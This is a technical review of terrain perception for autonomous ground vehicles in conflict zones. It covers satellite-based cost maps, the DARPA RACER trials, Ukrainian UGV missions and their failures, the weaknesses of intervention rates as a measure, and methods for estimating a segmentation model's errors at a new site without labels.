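Overhead images can show a route before any ground vehicle has driven it. *OVERSEEC* (Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2026) turns a satellite image and a written instruction, such as "go over the trail, but avoid the puddle", into a cost map. A language model reads the instruction and lists the types of terrain, a segmentation model finds them in the image, and the language model writes code that assigns the costs. An operator can change the instruction and get a new map within minutes, without retraining.

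The software gives the highest cost to any ground it can't match to a listed type. This default favours false-blocked errors over false-drivable ones. It doesn't help if the segmentation model mistakes a crater for part of the trail. The example tests involved roads, grass and baseball fields, not war damage.

Image resolution matters too. A 2 m crater is 20 pixels across in the test images, which had 10 cm pixels. It would be four pixels across with 50 cm pixels and invisible with 10 m pixels.

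A view from straight above also hides depth. Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments*, note that even cliffs aren't always visible in satellite images. They added elevation data and marked steep slopes as deadly. This would work for a new crater only if someone had measured the elevation after the shell landed.

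Sivaprakasam and colleagues' method uses satellite images only during training. It finds ground that looks, from above, like areas an off-road vehicle has already driven through, and estimates how easy that ground would be to cross. A planner then draws possible routes over the whole map. A network learns from these routes to judge, using a single camera image, which directions lead to good long-distance routes. They report that people had to intervene less often than with earlier methods in tests covering more than 1,500 m of driving on five courses.

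This approach suits a war zone better than steering by a stored map. The finished network needs no satellite image of the place it enters, so there is no image to go out of date. Steering by a stored map also requires an accurate position. If jamming shifts the vehicle's estimated position by 5 m, a 2 m crater on the map will be misplaced by more than its own width.

Coupvent des Graviers and colleagues say that heavy shelling rapidly changes where vehicles can drive, but they give no rate. A simple model shows how much the rate matters. If new craters appear on a route at random, at an average of $\lambda$ per day, the chance that an image $t$ days old still shows every crater is

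$$P = e^{-\lambda t}$$

On a route that gets one new crater every two days, $\lambda$ is 0.5. The chance that no new crater has appeared since an image was taken is 98% after an hour, 61% after a day and 3% after a week. Real shells land in clusters, so a road might stay unchanged for a week and then get ten craters in an hour. A drone flight just before the mission is therefore far more useful than last week's satellite image, even if the satellite image is sharper.

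## What field trials and front-line use show

A benchmark score measures only how well a perception model's output matches the labels. The result of a field trial also depends on the planner, the brakes, the mud and the people in charge. Trials therefore provide the most realistic evidence about a UGV, but when one goes wrong it can be hard to tell whether the perception model was at fault.

### DARPA's RACER programme

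RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) was a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, that began in 2021 and held eight experiments. It aimed to produce off-road driving software for any vehicle with suitable sensors. In the first phase, teams from Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and the University of Washington wrote software for the same model of two-ton buggy, which DARPA supplied. The minimum goal was to match a human driver's off-road speed.

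The table uses figures from DARPA's *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022), HSToday's copy of the 2023 announcement, and DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024).

| Experiment | Place and date | Runs | Total distance | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fort Irwin, California, spring 2022 | Over 40, of about 3 km | About 130 km | Just under 32 km/h |
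| 3 | Fort Irwin, March 2023 | Over 55, of 6 to 18 km | 396 km | About 40 km/h |
| 4 | Texas, late 2023 | Over 30, of 5 to 16 km | Over 241 km | Up to 48 km/h |

The distance for Experiment 1 is the number of runs multiplied by their approximate length. Experiment 3 was the first with nobody in the vehicles, though a safety operator followed in a chase vehicle. It covered 396 km in 24.6 hours, an average of 16 km/h, which is less than half the top speed. That average is close to the 15 km/h that *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) gives as the upper end of typical speeds for Ukrainian ground robots.

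According to DARPA (2023), rocks, bushes, ditches and trees limited the vehicles' speed, and misjudging one could completely disable a vehicle. In Experiment 1, the teams struggled most with getting the vehicles to identify, classify and avoid obstacles at higher speeds. Experiment 2, at Camp Roberts in California, added steeper hills and slippery slopes.

Part of the difficulty is detecting hazards far enough ahead. By the stopping-distance formula used earlier, a vehicle at 48 km/h needs about 20 m to stop on firm ground and 51 m in mud, so it must detect hazards much farther ahead in mud. *RoadRunner* (2024) compared a learned model with X-Racer, JPL's driving software. X-Racer detected hazards reliably near the vehicle, but beyond 25 m the learned model had the better F1 score, which combines missed hazards and false alarms. However, *RoadRunner* built its reference map in hindsight,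 and at close range the map roughly matches X-Racer's output. A hole that X-Racer missed even from nearby would probably be missing from the map too.

The limit on speed remains. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes a one-fifth-scale off-road truck that drives itself at 6 to 10 m/s. Its developers cap the speed at about 10 m/s (36 km/h) because above that the sensor data smear and the sensors' range leaves too little time to react.

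Experiment 4 is the most useful of the RACER trials for judging transfer. Neither of the two remaining teams had driven in the Texas training areas or seen sensor data from them, and DARPA allowed no practice runs. The teams could adapt their software only on site during the experiment. DARPA reports successful runs across creeks and through obstructed ditches, and says the vehicles performed as well at night as by day.

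DARPA's figures cover only successful runs and omit the number attempted. They also don't separate the first runs from those made after the teams had adapted their software. Comparing each team's first and last runs would show how much a few days of local data helped, which is close to what a unit entering a new area needs to know.

Intervention rates are the other gap in the reporting. Programme manager Stuart Young said in 2023 that the teams had gone faster while interacting less with the vehicles, and in 2024 that the second phase aimed for lower intervention rates. The announcements of Experiments 1, 3 and 4 give no rates. NASA JPL's *JPL RACER completes Experiment 5* (2024) claims new speed and distance records but also gives no figures.

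### RACER's last tests and retraining in a day

DARPA announced the end of the programme in *RACER's finish line* (January 2026), after the eighth and last experiment at Fort Irwin. In October 2025, army engineers used a 12-ton tracked RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. In November, soldiers playing the enemy in a live exercise sent the smaller RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. DARPA says its vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in that autumn's tests, but gives no distances, speeds or intervention counts.

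The announcement's most relevant claim for conflict-affected terrain is Young's statement that retraining a model for a new environment used to take weeks and now takes a day. If so, images from a vehicle's first mission could be used to improve the model before the second. DARPA doesn't say whether the day includes collecting and labelling images. It also gives no error rates from before and after retraining, so readers can't tell how much retraining improves accuracy.

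DARPA compares the software's perception to that of a driver who doesn't brake at the top of a hill, because roads rarely end abruptly. That assumption, though reasonable in peacetime, is dangerous on a shelled road. The software is also meant to become more cautious when something looks wrong, as a driver would on seeing traffic cones, but there may be no such warning of a fresh crater just beyond the crest until the vehicle is too close to stop.

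The RACER courses crossed desert, hills and scrub. DARPA does not mention collapsed buildings, burnt-out vehicles or shell craters in its accounts of them. The courses included ditches, so the trials are relevant to negative obstacles in general, but they are not evidence that the software could drive a vehicle across a bombed town.

Overland AI (2025), a company that grew out of the University of Washington's work, reports another test at Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri. Soldiers ran 15 missions with two of its vehicles, by day and night. Some soldiers planned two simultaneous missions, with more than 20 checkpoints and five tasks per vehicle, in under three minutes. This is decent evidence that soldiers can operate the planning software, but the test provides almost no evidence about perception because the company did not publish distances driven or numbers of interventions.

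### The Lava regiment's 20 km drive

In autumn 2026, Ukraine's Lava regiment sent a UGV on a supply run of about 20 km with driving software from a developer called Apex AI. According to Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator*, the vehicle drove itself for 93% of the route, and an operator drove one stretch of 1.4 km. The regiment calls it the first mission of its kind in combat.

Another UGV had driven the route and scanned it with lidar to make a 3D model. The supply vehicle navigated by this model, while its cameras identified the road, the roadsides and obstacles in real time. An operator could change the route and set the speed for each section.

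The scanning UGV had already got through the terrain, and the ground had been recorded in a 3D model before the supply vehicle set off. The cameras therefore mainly had to handle changes since the scan. An older scan would miss more of these changes, but the regiment has not given the scan's age. If the route gained one new crater every two days on average, a six-hour-old scan would have a 12% chance of missing at least one.

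Other reports leave out the 1.4 km that an operator drove. UNIAN, citing the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, says the vehicle travelled nearly 20 km without human intervention. UA.News published both versions. Its article *A Ukrainian ground drone carried out its first combat mission* includes the 1.4 km stretch and the 93% figure, while a later report says there was no operator intervention.

Perhaps someone rounded 18.6 km up to "nearly 20" and later accounts left out the rest. The 93% version is more believable because it is more specific and a unit publicising a success has little reason to invent a stretch that its software didn't drive. But both versions come from the regiment's own statements and social media posts, and neither has independent confirmation.

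Even the more careful version leaves out why the operator took over. If the 1.4 km was the shelled part of the route, the software drove only the easy ground. If the operator had always planned to drive the last stretch to the unloading point, the takeover was unrelated to perception. The regiment could explain the reason in a sentence, which would be more useful than the percentage.

Few other vehicles at the front drive themselves even this much. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes their autonomy as so far limited mainly to specific tasks. Bidochko reports that most supposedly autonomous systems follow predetermined paths or avoid simple obstacles. She also cites an estimate by the head of the manufacturer Ark Robotics that no more than 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

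### Why UGV missions fail at the front

No published count breaks down failed UGV missions by cause. The available evidence is a handful of statements by soldiers and manufacturers, nearly all about remotely driven vehicles.

Bidochko lists mines, first-person-view (FPV) drones, small-arms fire, broken communications and difficult terrain as frequent causes of loss. In one case, six robots sent to fetch a trapped soldier were destroyed before a seventh brought him back after a 64 km mission. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine and bomb-disposal technician, writes in Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* that Russian drones destroy most Ukrainian UGVs. That is probably right, but he gives no figures.

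Missions also end when a robot loses its link to the operator, and not only in Ukraine. Rivero drove a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013, and his team's missions failed most often because the robot lost contact behind buildings and ditches. Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine's 25,000 combat robots isn't hardware* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, considers the link the main constraint, as Kostiuk and colleagues do. A fibre-optic cable resists jamming, but RAND notes that a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut it.

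Breakdowns also seem to be common. The commander of a ground robotics unit in Ukraine's 108th Separate Assault Battalion told a military news site that many platforms pass their trials and then fail on their first real mission. Euromaidan Press reports that he blamed overheating electronics and weak components, and that mud and distance remain major obstacles. Bidochko says that vehicles that do well on test ranges often meet their hardest terrain for the first time in combat. If this causes mechanical failures, a perception model tuned on the same test ranges is unlikely to do better.

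The few numbers vary enormously:

| Who gave the figure | What they said |
|---|---|
| Head of Tencore, a manufacturer, in late 2025 | One brigade loses two to five UGVs a day |
| A platoon commander quoted by UNIAN | Three or four vehicles destroyed in a week |
| A Ukrainian officer | In some conditions, robots fail to arrive four times out of five |
| A UGV navigator | Of 100 missions like one he had guided, 95 would fail |

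The officer quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* blamed Russian drones and rough terrain. The navigator's estimate is weaker evidence. It comes from Isegoria's *If they ran 100 missions like that, 95 would fail*, a blog post that quotes a news report, and it concerns a casualty evacuation. The Starlink link dropped every five metres, and the robot took two and a half hours to cover 1.7 km.

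A rough calculation shows that failure rates this high can't be typical if failing usually means losing the vehicle. Ukrainian UGVs completed more than 100,000 missions in 2026 up to 20 August, so if four out of five attempts had failed, there would have been more than 400,000 failures. Rivero puts deliveries in 2025 at 15,000, and the defence ministry had contracted some 22,000 more vehicles in 2026 by August. Even if all 37,000 had been lost on separate failed missions, they would account for 27% of 137,000 attempts.

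The real share of attempts that end in a loss should be well below 27%, since many of those vehicles are still running or had not yet been delivered. However, the calculation leaves out vehicles bought in other ways, and it can't be used to set an upper limit on the number of missions in which the vehicle turned back or had to be towed home.

A loss is also hard to attribute to a single cause. If a UGV gets stuck in a crater and a drone destroys it ten minutes later, the crew would reasonably record an attack, although the vehicle might have survived if it had kept moving. Likewise, if software stops the vehicle in front of a field it could have crossed and a drone then hits it, the false-blocked error can be recorded as enemy action. Bidochko notes that when the video feed cuts out, the vehicle may get no further than a crater or an open stretch of road. If a drone then hit it in the crater,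 the loss would have three causes: the lost feed, the crater and the drone. A better record would list the events in order, including any stop or lost link before the hit.

Human drivers don't set a very high standard for software either. Rivero once spent nearly 40 minutes inching his robot down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb. None of its four cameras clearly showed what the tracks were about to hit, so he stopped every few metres and switched between grainy pictures to work out the shape of the ground. Software with a working lidar might have mapped the ground better.

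### Rescue exercises on rubble

Search-and-rescue exercises can reproduce the debris of a conflict zone, but not the shelling. *The UMA-SAR Dataset* (Morales, Vázquez-Martín and colleagues, 2021) covers two exercises in Málaga, Spain, one simulating an earthquake and the other a terrorist attack. A vehicle carried an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and a lidar through a site with mounds of rubble, crushed vehicles and half-buried sewer pipes. Drama students played the victims.

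The vehicle covered 5.2 km in 77 minutes during the exercises, an average of about 4 km/h. A person drove it the whole way, for safety and manoeuvrability, so the exercises did not test whether software could drive it. The recordings could still be used to test a perception model, particularly on people amid debris, because the thermal and ordinary images largely overlap. But the camera was about 1.7 m above the ground, well above the roughly 0.5 m of a small UGV.

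Morales and colleagues also list 13 earlier datasets from disaster robotics. Most come from training sites, mock-ups or simulations. Only one comes from actual disasters, and its images were taken from the air. Several others, recorded mainly to test mapping, come from Disaster City, a training site in Texas with a mock collapsed car park.

In one of the 13, the TEDUSAR team took a robot to a tunnel accident exercise with a 3D lidar, thermal, stereo and other cameras, and an arm carrying a radar and a second lidar. Under the difficult conditions and time pressure of the drill, only the ordinary cameras and the 3D lidar worked. A UGV design that relies on a thermal camera to find casualties, or on a second lidar to detect a fault in the first, should allow for losing that sensor.

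### What an intervention rate can and cannot show

An intervention is any moment when a person takes over from the software. Developers usually report how far a vehicle drives per intervention, or what share of the distance it drives itself. Vehicles with the same share can need help at very different rates. The Lava vehicle drove itself for 93% of the distance, with one takeover of 1.4 km. A vehicle with 140 takeovers of 10 m each over the same distance would also reach 93%, but it would need help every 143 m on average.

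The rate is useful for comparing two versions of the software on the same course, in the same weather and with the same safety driver. It also measures how much work is left for people, which matters to the Lava regiment because it wants one dispatcher to manage several vehicles. If each of five vehicles independently needs a driver 7% of the time, two or more will need one at once about 4% of the time. At least one then has to wait, possibly in the open. Jamming could affect all five together, so the real figure would probably be higher.

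Comparisons between different routes are much less reliable. Suppose Model A requires an intervention every 10 km on intact track and every 0.5 km on cratered ground, while Model B drives twice as far between interventions on both surfaces. The table shows the average distance between interventions on two 20 km routes.

| Model | 19 km intact, 1 km cratered | 10 km intact, 10 km cratered |
|---|---|---|
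| A | 5.1 km | 1.0 km |
| B | 10.3 km | 1.9 km |

If A's developers test on the first route and B's on the second, A appears to be 2.7 times better, although it is only half as good on any given piece of ground. This can happen without any cheating, because a sensible crew sends its robot along the easiest route available. Bidochko finds that ground robots do best on repeatable missions with known routes. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* quotes an observer who saw operators use one supply route for half a year. Such repetition makes an ambush easier, and software that learned the route could need very few interventions there but do badly in the next village.

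An intervention also doesn't show what would have happened without it. In trials of a full-size off-road vehicle with a safety driver aboard, *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) logged each run as either a success or a takeover. A nervous driver will take over more often than a relaxed one with the same software. A takeover also counts the same whether the vehicle was about to enter a crater or wrongly refused to cross a bush. Replaying the sensor data afterwards to see where the software would have steered could separate the false-drivable errors from the false-blocked ones.

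The measure has a further weakness near the front, because nobody can intervene without a link. A vehicle that loses contact and drives on by itself records no interventions, whether or not it reaches the trench. The missions where autonomy matters most would therefore get a perfect score.

Vehicles that never come back distort the record in another way. Suppose 100 UGVs each set out on a 10 km mission, 10 disappear halfway, and the other 90 return after an average of one intervention each. The returning vehicles have had 90 interventions in 900 km, or one every 10 km. Adding the missing vehicles' 50 km and counting each disappearance as an intervention gives 100 in 950 km, or one every 9.5 km. The rate barely changes, although the unit has lost a tenth of its vehicles. Losses need to be reported separately, as a share of the vehicles sent out.

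Ukraine's official records can't yet supply that figure. Reporting was optional when the Delta system began recording UGV missions at the end of 2025, and 82 units had 4,300 logistics missions verified within two weeks in December, according to LB.ua (2026). The published totals leave out failures, so units would also have to log each departure. They could do this in Delta, which they already use, and a drone overhead could record what happened to the vehicles that didn't return.

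## What can be known about errors at a site with no labelled images

Ukraine's published records leave out failed missions, and a benchmark score applies only to the benchmark's own images. A unit about to send a vehicle into an unfamiliar village has labelled images from elsewhere, perhaps some unlabelled drone images of the village, and no direct measurement of how often its model will be wrong there. Researchers have worked on this problem for two decades, mostly outside robotics. Their theoretical work shows that estimating the error requires an assumption about how the village differs from the training data. All the practical methods make such an assumption, and shelling tends to make it false.

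### A limit on the error at a new site

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result. It covers two-class tasks, such as sorting pixels into drivable and not drivable. If $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error rate of a model $h$ in the source, where it trained, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is its error rate in the target, where the vehicle will use it, then

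$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The source error is easy to measure with labelled images that the model did not train on. A good model trained on city images might get 4% of pixels wrong.

The second term measures how much the source and target differ for models in $\mathcal{H}$, the set of all models the developer could have trained. Any two of these models disagree on some share of the pixels in the source and some share in the target, and half of $d$ is the largest difference between those two shares for any pair. Disagreement implies error because, with only two classes, one of the two models must be wrong wherever they differ. If a pair disagrees on 40% of the pixels in a ruined village, at least one of them is wrong on 20% or more of the village's pixels.

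Developers can estimate this distance from unlabelled images of both places by training a classifier to guess which place an image came from. If the classifier is wrong for a share $e$ of the images from each place, half of $d$ is about $1 - 2e$. Guessing at random ($e = 0.5$) gives a distance of zero. If the classifier can tell a German street from a shelled Ukrainian road 98% of the time, half of $d$ is about 0.96. Adding the 4% source error brings the limit to 100% before the third term is added, so even a model that got every pixel wrong would fall within it.

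The estimate also has a margin of error, which grows with the complexity of the models. The formula adds another 0.75 even for models with a complexity (VC dimension) of only 10, at 95% confidence and with 5,354 images from each place, as many as in WarNav's unlabelled set. Segmentation networks, with millions of parameters, are far more complex. The bound therefore never produces a usable number for a UGV, but it shows what would have to be true for transfer to work.

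The third term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the best single model for both places:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)\right]$$

Calculating $\lambda$ requires $\varepsilon_T$, the error at the new site, and therefore labels from that site. Ben-David and colleagues mostly treat $\lambda$ as small. That is reasonable for one of their examples, a spam filter for a new user, because people largely agree on what spam is.

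Assuming that $\lambda$ is small is less reasonable for shelled roads. Brown water on a road in peacetime is usually a puddle, but on a shelled road it may fill a crater. If such patches cover 2% of the pixels in both places, look identical, and are always puddles in one and craters in the other, any model must get them wrong in one of the two, so $\lambda$ is at least 2%. Even an error this small matters, because on the shelled road those pixels show the craters where the vehicle gets stuck.

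### Making two places look alike can backfire

A popular family of adaptation methods is designed to shrink the second term. These methods train the network to keep the source error low while learning features, the internal numbers on which it bases its labels, that have the same distribution in the source and the target. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a small example in which both conditions are met perfectly and the model still fails completely on the target.

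Each input in the example is a single number. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −½ and 0 below it. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1½ and 0 above it. A model that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ and 0 elsewhere makes no errors in either domain, so $\lambda$ is zero.

The network moves the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1. Both sets then fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so the measured distance between them is zero. But their correct labels are now opposite, so a model with no errors on the source gets every target input wrong. $\lambda$ has risen from 0 to 1, and a developer without target labels couldn't detect this, because the source score and the match between the two sets are both perfect.

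Differences in class frequency cause a similar problem. If drivable ground fills 40% of the source pixels but only 20% of those in a ruined village, a network with perfectly matched features labels the same share of pixels as drivable in both. If it makes no errors on the source, that share is 40%, so it wrongly labels at least 20% of the village's pixels as drivable. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off and suggest matching the class proportions as well, but a developer with no labels from the village would have to guess its proportions.

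### Two villages with the same pictures

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make adaptation reliable:

- unlabelled inputs from the two places are similar
- some model in the class does well in both
- any given input has the same correct label in both

They prove that if either of the first two assumptions is dropped, the remaining ones do not guarantee success for any algorithm that has no target labels. So even a developer who is certain that a given image means the same thing everywhere still needs the other two. The first clearly does not hold when a model trained on Cityscapes is used on shelled streets.

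The same paper also shows that reweighting, which gives more influence to training images that resemble the new site, can greatly help on one task and badly harm another, even when both tasks have identical training data and identical unlabelled images. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. It also shows that in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled, so drone pictures have some provable value.

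These results concern training a model. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result about measuring an existing model's accuracy. One can identify any model's target accuracy from labelled source data and unlabelled target data only if the assumptions also determine how the correct labels depend on the inputs at the target.

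Suppose the drone pictures of two villages are identical, and 10% of the pixels show brown water on the road. In one village the water is a few centimetres deep, and in the other it fills craters. A model that labels all the water as road, and everything else correctly, is 100% accurate in the first village and 90% accurate in the second. Any method that estimates accuracy from the pictures alone must give the same estimate for both, so it is off by at least 5 percentage points in one of them. A soldier could tell the villages apart by checking the water's depth with a stick, but that would provide labels for those pixels.

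### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a method, because many changes are milder than this. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) starts with labelled source images that the model did not train on. If the model is right on 90% of them, the developer picks a threshold $t$ such that its confidence is above $t$ on 90% of them. For $n$ unlabelled images from the new site, with confidences $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the estimated accuracy is the share above the same threshold:

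$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[c_i > t]$$

If $t$ is 0.7 and only 75% of the new images are above it, the estimated accuracy is 75%. For segmentation, the same calculation can use pixels instead of images. The number of images above the threshold has to match the number the model gets right, but they need not be the same images. The method assumes that the threshold that makes these numbers match on the source data also does so at the new site.

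Two simpler methods make related assumptions. One uses the model's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy. The other trains two models on the same data from different random starting points and uses the share of images on which they disagree as the estimate of the error rate. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each method's estimate and the true accuracy in some of Garg and colleagues' image classification tests.

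| Test images | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shift | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar subtypes | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The "new subtypes" rows are the most relevant to war damage. In these tests, a model might learn the class "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on others. WarNav's background class poses the same problem for a city-trained model, which learned the class from intact buildings and sky but has to apply it to craters and wrecks. ATC was the best of the three methods in every row, but its error nearly tripled on Living-17 when the subtypes were new. An estimate of 85% is of little use to a commander if the typical error is 11 to 18 points.

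Disagreement between two models does not reveal the mistakes they share. In a hypothetical test on 100 patches of crater, two city-trained models each label 80 as road. They agree on 90, so their disagreement gives an estimated error of 10%, when each model's true error is 80%. Models trained on different datasets, such as Cityscapes and the earthquake photographs, should share fewer mistakes. Their disagreement would then be a better warning sign, but it would no longer estimate either model's error.

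Another approach predicts accuracy from the distance between datasets, since accuracy tends to fall as that distance grows. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) fits a line to several datasets with known accuracy and uses it to estimate accuracy on a new one. Garg and colleagues tested a similar line that measured distance by the drop in average confidence. Fitting it on familiar subtypes cut its error on new ones from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without any fitting. A line fitted to fog, rain and night would probably be similarly unreliable on craters.

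### The record on segmentation and driving

Most work on estimating segmentation accuracy without labels uses medical scans. *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (2022) extended ATC to segmentation, with a separate threshold for each class. The separate thresholds helped most in segmentation, where some classes cover far more pixels than others. *Performance Estimation for Supervised Medical Image Segmentation Models on Unlabeled Data* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes another estimator for models used in clinics.

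*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It combines several confidence scores and covers six tasks in 6,572 test settings. Three of the tasks are segmentation of brain, prostate and heart scans. The researchers report cutting the estimation error for segmentation by more than half compared with earlier methods. They focus on acquisition shifts, such as a scanner from a different manufacturer. The scan still shows a prostate, whereas a shelled road differs from an intact one physically as well as in how the camera records it.

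Li and colleagues don't calibrate the background class, because models nearly always do well on it in scans and including it destabilised the results. This is a problem for UGVs, because in WarNav that class includes craters, rubble and wrecks. The estimate for the road class could still reveal some missed craters, since a crater mistaken for road is a false positive for that class.

Precision is the share of pixels a model labels "road" that really are road. A UGV developer would want this measure most for safety, because the remaining pixels are mostly false-drivable errors or confusions with other drivable ground. In Li and colleagues' classification tests, precision was much harder to estimate than accuracy, which researchers usually report. Estimates of precision were off by 31 points on average with existing methods, and still by 27 points with separate parameters for each class. Estimates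 of accuracy were off by only about 6 points.

The test closest to driving is *LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025), which estimated how well a lane detector performed in new scenes, weather and times of day. It left out methods based on agreement between models because running several models takes too much computation. Its own method feeds features of the image and of each detected lane into a small network that predicts the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections. The prediction was off by 0.117 on average, so it might be 0.58 or 0.82 when the true score is 0.70.

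Wu and colleagues also had images in which the detector found no lanes, which could mean an empty road or a total failure. An empty result from a crater detector is just as ambiguous, and missing a crater is more dangerous than reporting one that isn't there. Still, the method's estimates ranked the test conditions fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.727, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A unit might find such a ranking somewhat useful when choosing between two routes, even if it couldn't trust either route's score.

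No one appears to have published a test of any of these estimators on images of war damage. A researcher could test ATC by setting its threshold on Cityscapes, estimating accuracy on WarNav's 200 labelled photographs without using the labels, and then comparing the estimate with the true accuracy.

### Detecting what the model has not seen before

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those the model was trained on. Detecting such inputs is easier than estimating accuracy, because it only requires identifying what is unfamiliar. A detector gives every pixel an anomaly score, and the vehicle avoids or slows down for anything that scores above a threshold.

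Softmax probabilities are a poor anomaly score, since they can be high for a patch that fits every class badly. An energy score, one of the measures that Wu and colleagues adapted for lanes, keeps the information that softmax discards. If $z_j$ is the network's score for class $j$, then

$$E = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

In the earlier softmax example, a patch of crater had scores of 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0. Subtracting 7 from each score leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy from −2.5 to 4.5, so a detector with a threshold of 0 would flag the lower-scoring patch and pass the original. Energy helps only if the network gives craters low scores for every class. If churned earth scores highly as "terrain", its energy is low and the detector passes it.

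The test sets mostly place an odd object in an ordinary driving scene. *MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) lists six earlier driving datasets with unfamiliar objects, ranging from 100 to 6,625 images. On one of these, the obstacle set from *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, the best detector in the original 2021 tests missed about a third of the obstacles. The obstacles covered so little of each image that the detector could classify nearly everything else as normal.

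On a shelled street, most of the image may be unlike the training data. In a made-up example, a detector gives intact asphalt an anomaly score of 1, a crater 6, a muddy but firm road 6.5 and rubble 7. A threshold of 5 flags everything except the asphalt, and the vehicle stops. Raising the threshold to 6.6 lets the vehicle use the muddy road but also drive into the crater. No threshold can allow the muddy road and exclude the crater, because the score measures how unusual the ground looks rather than whether it is dangerous.

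MUAD allows a partial test of this. It contains 10,413 computer-generated images, of which 3,420 are for training and show only normal weather and familiar objects. The test images are divided into seven subsets. Some have unfamiliar objects, some have fog, rain or snow at two levels of severity, and two combine the weather with the objects. The combined subsets show whether a detector can still pick out an unfamiliar object when the rest of the scene has changed. But war damage changes a street in different ways from fog, and a comparable test for it would need photographs sorted by how badly the scene is damaged.

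Real models can also be wrong without being uncertain. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested two models on Cityscapes images with added fog and rain. In a foggy example, both misclassified the left side of the image as a building. The model that was stronger overall sometimes showed no extra uncertainty where it was wrong.

Unlabelled images from the site can help a network identify its own errors. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) trains a network on many such images so that a single threshold separates the pixels it labels correctly from those it gets wrong. On 700 labelled images from three domains, the method outperformed standard out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors and needed no more computing power than an ordinary segmentation network. It suits a site that differs throughout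 from the labelled training data, because the network learns what the site normally looks like. The images must be collected first, so the method could help on a third or fourth mission but not on the first.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control provides a guarantee instead of an estimate. It limits the average error for any model and any distribution of images, under one condition. The software accepts a label only if the pixel's uncertainty is below a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise marks the pixel as uncertain. The developer runs the model on $n$ labelled calibration images and gives each a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of impassable pixels that the software accepted as drivable. If $\hat{R}(\tau)$ is the average loss and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable average, the developer picks the loosest threshold for which

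$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra $1/(n+1)$ allows for the next image having the maximum loss. For a limit of 5%, the average loss must be at most 4.05% on 100 calibration images, or 0.25% on 20. With fewer than 19 images, no threshold qualifies.

The limit applies to an average over images, so a 5% limit would permit a loss of 5% on every image, or no loss on 19 images and a total loss on the twentieth. Software can also meet any limit by marking everything as uncertain. A planner would probably treat uncertain ground as impassable, so false-drivable errors would stay within the limit but false-blocked errors would increase.

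The calibration images and the next image must be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random frames from one long drive roughly meet this condition, but calibration frames from a quarry in Germany followed by a frame from a shelled village do not.

A model that meets a loss limit on the calibration images can exceed it at a new site where the mix of terrain differs. Suppose the average loss is 2% on intact ground and 40% on cratered ground, and 5% of the calibration images show craters. The overall loss is 3.9%, which meets the 5% limit with 100 calibration images. If 60% of the images at the new site show craters, the loss there is 24.8%, about five times the limit. If only the mix has changed, the developer can correct for it by giving the cratered images more weight, but this requires knowing the mix at the new site. The craters there may also look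 nothing like the few in the calibration set.

Even a successful calibration at the site would be valid only until the next shelling, because images taken afterwards would not be exchangeable with the calibration images.

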